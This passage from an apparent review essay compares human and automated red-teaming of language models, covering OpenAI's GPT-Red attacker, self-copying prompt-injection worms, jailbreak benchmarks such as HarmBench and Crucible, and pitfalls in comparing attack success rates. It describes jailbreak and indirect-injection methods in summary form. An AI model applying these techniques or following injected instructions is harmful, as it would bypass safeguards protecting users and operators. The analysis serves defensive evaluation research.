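The last row of the table is the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one collection of tasks from each area and all tasks for coding agents out of training. GPT-5.6 became more robust on all of these, so it had learned more than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. But it still failed nearly half the time on the hardest set. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

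The higher scores are easier to explain. People had written the saved attacks for older models, and a new model can resist old attacks without being safe from new ones. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 by trying them out, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Its success rate is therefore low partly because it was checking repairs to weaknesses it had found itself, as attacker A did in the first section. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. Samvelyan and colleagues' repaired model also looked almost flawless until they ran a new search on it.

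A low average success rate can also mask scenarios in which attacks often succeed. In August, OpenAI added results for three versions of GPT-5.6 to the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates of indirect injections as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If every scenario carried the same 3.77% risk, an attacker with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once 54% of the time (1 − 0.9623²⁰). If the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, attacks would succeed much more often in those and almost never in the rest. In either case, real attackers would probably succeed less often than GPT-Red, because OpenAI ran its challenge test without the other safeguards that protect the model in a product.

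### One developer on both sides

GPT-Red began as a GPT model, and the defenders that Wallace and colleagues name are GPT models too. Models from one company probably have much of their training in common, and therefore some of their weaknesses. Using many defenders encourages variety only where their weaknesses differ, because GPT-Red would still be rewarded every time for an attack that works on every GPT model. The attacker and defenders could also share a blind spot, so that GPT-Red would rarely try a certain attack and the defenders would rarely learn to resist it.

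The training rules also exclude some attacks, though they make the rest more realistic. For indirect injection, GPT-Red could change only one tool result or a limited set of files, so it didn't practise attacks spread across several sources. For jailbreaks, a filter rejected anything that didn't look like a plausible user conversation, which would rule out most of GCG's suffixes. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on images, attacks over several messages and jailbreaks, and they plan to broaden its training.

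OpenAI ran the tests itself and keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that outsiders can't use it for real attacks. This precaution is reasonable, but it also prevents other researchers from measuring how varied the attacks are. The injection challenge is the closest thing to an outside benchmark, although OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper on it. Testing GPT-Red on another company's models, or another company's attacker on GPT-5.6, would show whether GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 share a blind spot.

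### New goals since July

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that spread like a computer worm, copying themselves from one agent's output into material that other agents may read. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a hidden instruction made an email assistant quote the whole malicious email in its reply. Other examples spread through files and Slack messages. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations.

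OpenAI found this new kind of failure by giving the attacker a new goal, which was that an injection also had to make the target repeat the injection in its output. CBINEWS reports that a GPT-Red-style attacker built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks. GPT-5.5, working as an ordinary coding agent, found the more elaborate Slack attack. The new goal may have mattered more than GPT-Red's special training, since a model without that training could also pursue it. OpenAI has now made self-copying one of the goals it uses to train future models.

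Indirect injection remains harder to stop than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for its newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests match those used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate fell from 0.05% to 0.01% for direct attacks, but only from 3.77% to 2.87% for indirect ones.

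Jailbreak resistance has not improved steadily either. OpenAI reported that it had regressed in two later models, according to the summary of their November system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company responded by adjusting where the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks were one of the areas in which GPT-Red had trained less, although the summary doesn't link the regression to that gap.

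## People, attacker models and gradient search on the same targets

Researchers have mostly tested the methods described so far on targets they chose themselves, so the results rarely show whether one kind of attacker finds what another misses. A few studies have tested several kinds of attacker on the same targets. All found that no method works best everywhere, but most don't report which failures each attacker found.

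### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attack methods comparable. They had found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers, with few attacks in common. The benchmark has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. They used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. The methods included GCG and other token searches, attacker models such as PAIR, and existing jailbreak templates written by people.

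Every target model generated its most likely next token at each step and could write up to 512 tokens. Fixing the length mattered because changing it could shift success rates by up to 30% under the older judges, which only checked for refusal phrases. A trained classifier judged most of the replies. It counted an attempt at the harmful task as a success, even a flawed one, such as malicious code with a bug.

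In *HarmBench*, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Robustness differed greatly between model families but didn't depend on size within a family, so a ranking of attacks on one family may not hold on another. *HarmBench* also provides little evidence about people as attackers, because nobody adapted its human-written templates to a target.

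In one HarmBench experiment, training a model against gradient search left many of the failures that attacker models find. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model against GCG, updating the suffixes as the model changed. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust existing models. The training helped less against PAIR and other attacker models, whose attacks look nothing like GCG's.

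Newer attacks haven't changed the general result. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced many published attacks and ran them on ten models. The strongest attacks exceeded a 90% success rate on at most eight of the ten. The paper also warns that small or outdated collections of attacks miss newer mechanisms, which can make a model look safer than it is.

### Four kinds of attacker against twelve defences

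Benchmarks usually run each attack with standard settings, but a real attacker can study a defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used an attacker model trained with GRPO, a language-model search much like Rainbow Teaming, and GCG. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

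| Attacker | Defences attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 1 | 96% success |
| Trained attacker model | 4 | 98% to 100% on three; over 80% accuracy at the attacker's chosen task on the fourth |
| Language-model search | 8 | About 90% or more on six; 71% on one; 76% or 95% on the last, depending on what the attacker knew about the defence |
| People | Several of the same eight | At least one person succeeded in every scenario |

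These figures are strong evidence against the defences, but they can't be used to rank the attackers. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and they used gradient search only once because they consider it unreliable on text. The trained attacker was never tested on the same defence as the people. It and gradient search were both tested on one defence, with success rates of 98% and 96% on the same requests. Both must therefore have succeeded on at least 94% of those requests, although they may have exploited different weaknesses.

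The most useful comparison covers 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attacked. The search broke 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries each. People broke all 29, but up to several hundred people worked on a scenario, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have done much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot. In OpenAI's test of GPT-Red, the machine had the advantage because Wallace and colleagues let it rehearse its attacks.

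Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. Much of the human lead therefore came from having many people attack. Still, the search doesn't seem to have added new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues looked over its attempts and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

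### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

Public challenges provide far more data, but nobody controls who attacks what. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a practice platform run by the security company Dreadnode. The attempts covered 30 challenges, many of which ask the user to get a secret string out of a language model. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they ran any automated session on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

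Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often few users automated, so an uneven mix of challenges probably doesn't explain the gap. The bigger problem is that people choose when to automate. Someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so the easy successes count as manual, which makes automation look worse than it is. But people who write scripts are probably more skilled and determined than average and might have succeeded by hand as well, which makes automation look better than it is. We can't tell from the data which effect is larger.

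More than half of the "automated" cases (187 of 347) also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded less often than the purely automated ones (63.1% versus 76.9%), perhaps because many people turned to scripts only after failing by hand.

Another problem is that the definition of automation partly depends on persistence. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They trained a classifier on these labels to help sort the rest, and it relied most on the number of requests. They report an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The first average can't apply to all 868 sessions labelled automated, since they would then contain more attempts than the whole data set, but the difference in volume is clearly large.

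The number of attempts alone can produce a large gap in success rates. About 2% of attempts on Crucible succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 15% in eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸) and 87% in 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A script that only repeated an ordinary attack 100 times could therefore look almost six times as successful as a person who stopped after eight.

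*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) assigned language models 70 Crucible challenges instead of letting them choose, and gave them the instructions and starter code that people receive. Most models had ten runs at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 (61%) at least once, but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs. There is no equally controlled figure for people, who choose which challenges to start and when to stop.

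*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes another set of challenge conversations, in which automatically generated attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 cases (23.5%) and no main family of hand-written attacks succeeded in more than about 17%. With only 51 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the automated attacks' success rate is about 14% to 37%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What makes success rates hard to compare

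A 2% success rate on one try becomes 87% over 100 tries only if every request has the same 2% chance on every try. If the attack always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the success rate after 100 tries is still 2%. If half the requests have a 4% chance on each try and the other half have none, the average for one try is also 2%, but the rate after 100 tries is 49%. Converting a one-try success rate into a rate for 100 tries therefore requires knowing how success varies between requests.

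The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a set of stored replies that looked like many attempts but were one attempt repeated. This can happen when neither the prompt nor the target's behaviour varies randomly.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) confirms Chouldechova and colleagues' finding that repetition alone can get harmful answers from Llama 2 7B. The researchers tested 50 undisguised requests and used a Qwen3 model to judge the replies. With one reply per request, the judge counted no successes. With 100 replies per request, at the software's default randomness, it counted successes on 25 of the 50 requests (50%). One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%.

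Giving each attacker the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the time and compute per try differ between attackers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG needs about 256,000 queries per success, while *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that PAIR needs several dozen. But a single GCG query takes much less compute than a round of PAIR, and a person might spend minutes on one message.

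Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed science-fiction template with a method that rewrites the request over several rounds. With one reply for the template and up to 25 for rewriting, the template succeeded on 32% of requests and rewriting on 64%. With at most five replies for each, the template succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. Rewriting also had only one starting point in the second comparison, down from five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

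The choice of judge can have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and assessed the replies with three judges. The keyword judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second judge was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third, a Qwen3 judge, scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives averages over the three target models for four of the attacks.

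| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (attacker model) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG (gradient search) | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Science-fiction template | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |

Under two of the judges, the attacker model beats gradient search by 25 points. Under the third, gradient search leads the attacker model by only nine cases out of 150, which could be chance, and the fixed template beats both. The other differences are large. Translation falls from first place to last because many replies just translate the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final replies from one target did. The keyword judge is clearly wrong about such replies. For the other attacks, nobody has checked enough replies by hand to say which judge is right.

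Attackers also pursue different goals. Success means a secret string on Crucible, a harmful answer in *HarmBench* and an unwanted action by an agent in much of Nasr and colleagues' study, so a higher success rate in one doesn't mean its attackers are better. Contest rules also affect the figures. Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. In one scenario, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without a defence to 43.7% with one. Resubmissions by successful contestants are a more likely explanation than the defence helping them.

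Some benchmarks now standardise these choices. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) runs each attack with the settings that gave it the highest success rates across the tested models, and doesn't test any model used to create the attacks. It also warns that an attack's published success rate may not hold on newer models.

### Do different attackers find the same failures?

Even a perfectly fair comparison of success rates doesn't show whether two methods break the same requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that GCG and the best human-written templates, tested on the same set of requests against Vicuna, each succeeded on 56% of them. The two might have broken exactly the same requests, in which case using both adds no coverage. Or they might have both broken as few as 12% of the requests, in which case together they broke every request in the set.

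In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 240 *HarmBench* requests against defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They counted the requests on which at least one attack succeeded. Experienced red-teamers then attacked the same requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes per person.

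Against one defence, latent adversarial training, GCG broke 7 requests, PAIR 14 and all six automated attacks together 24. People broke 181, including at least 157 that no automated attack broke. The automated attacks complemented each other, since the other five broke at least ten requests that PAIR missed. It is unclear whether they broke any that people didn't. People failed on 59 requests, and anywhere from none to all of the 24 that automated attacks broke could be among them. Across three defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks.

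These results can't all be credited to human creativity, because the automated attacks sent a single message, while about 92% of people's successes took several. An attacker model that holds a conversation might have found many of the same failures. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, which works this way, because its code wasn't yet available. The results are stronger evidence that single-message tests miss many failures than that automated attacks in general miss them.

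Automated tests can also rank defences wrongly. Li and colleagues' manual attacks succeeded more often against a defence called Cygnet than against a related one, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. Changing the target can also alter which requests fail. In *AJAR* (2026), giving the target tools made some requests more likely to succeed and others less, so the average success rate showed only part of the change.

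The clearest overlap figures from 2026 compare versions of one attacker rather than different kinds. When Maple and colleagues gave PAIR a single round against Mistral-7B, its three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and on 48% together. If the three succeeded independently of one another, the expected total would be

1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76) ≈ 49%.

PAIR's three sets of instructions succeeded on the same requests about as often as chance would predict. This might mean that they find different failures, or just that PAIR had three tries. If the best set had a 24% chance of success on each try at every request, three tries would succeed on about 56% of requests. Running one set three times would help separate these explanations by showing whether it succeeds on fewer requests than the three different sets do.

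Counting distinct weaknesses instead of requests would come closer to measuring coverage. Wei and colleagues report that their automated system found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, at 3.9 times the rate of human experts with the same number of queries, which implies about 12 for the experts. The overlap between the two sets can be used to estimate the total number of vulnerabilities, with a method ecologists use for animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. With n₁ animals in the first group, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is n₁n₂/m. If all 12 of the experts' vulnerabilities were among the system's 47, the estimated total would be 47 × 12/12 = 47, and the search would look complete. If only six were, the estimate would be 94, and about 41 would remain unfound. The formula assumes that the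 two searches are independent, so its estimate is too low if both tend to find the same easy failures. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it also misses any weakness that neither search could find.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses people and software together. It compares random combinations of jailbreak techniques with expert-guided ones, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. On the two susceptible models, expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search, and those it found were more likely to work in several areas at once. Neither approach found any on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Claude and GPT models in the study, so the two approaches can't be compared on this measure for those models. Both could have missed the same jailbreaks.
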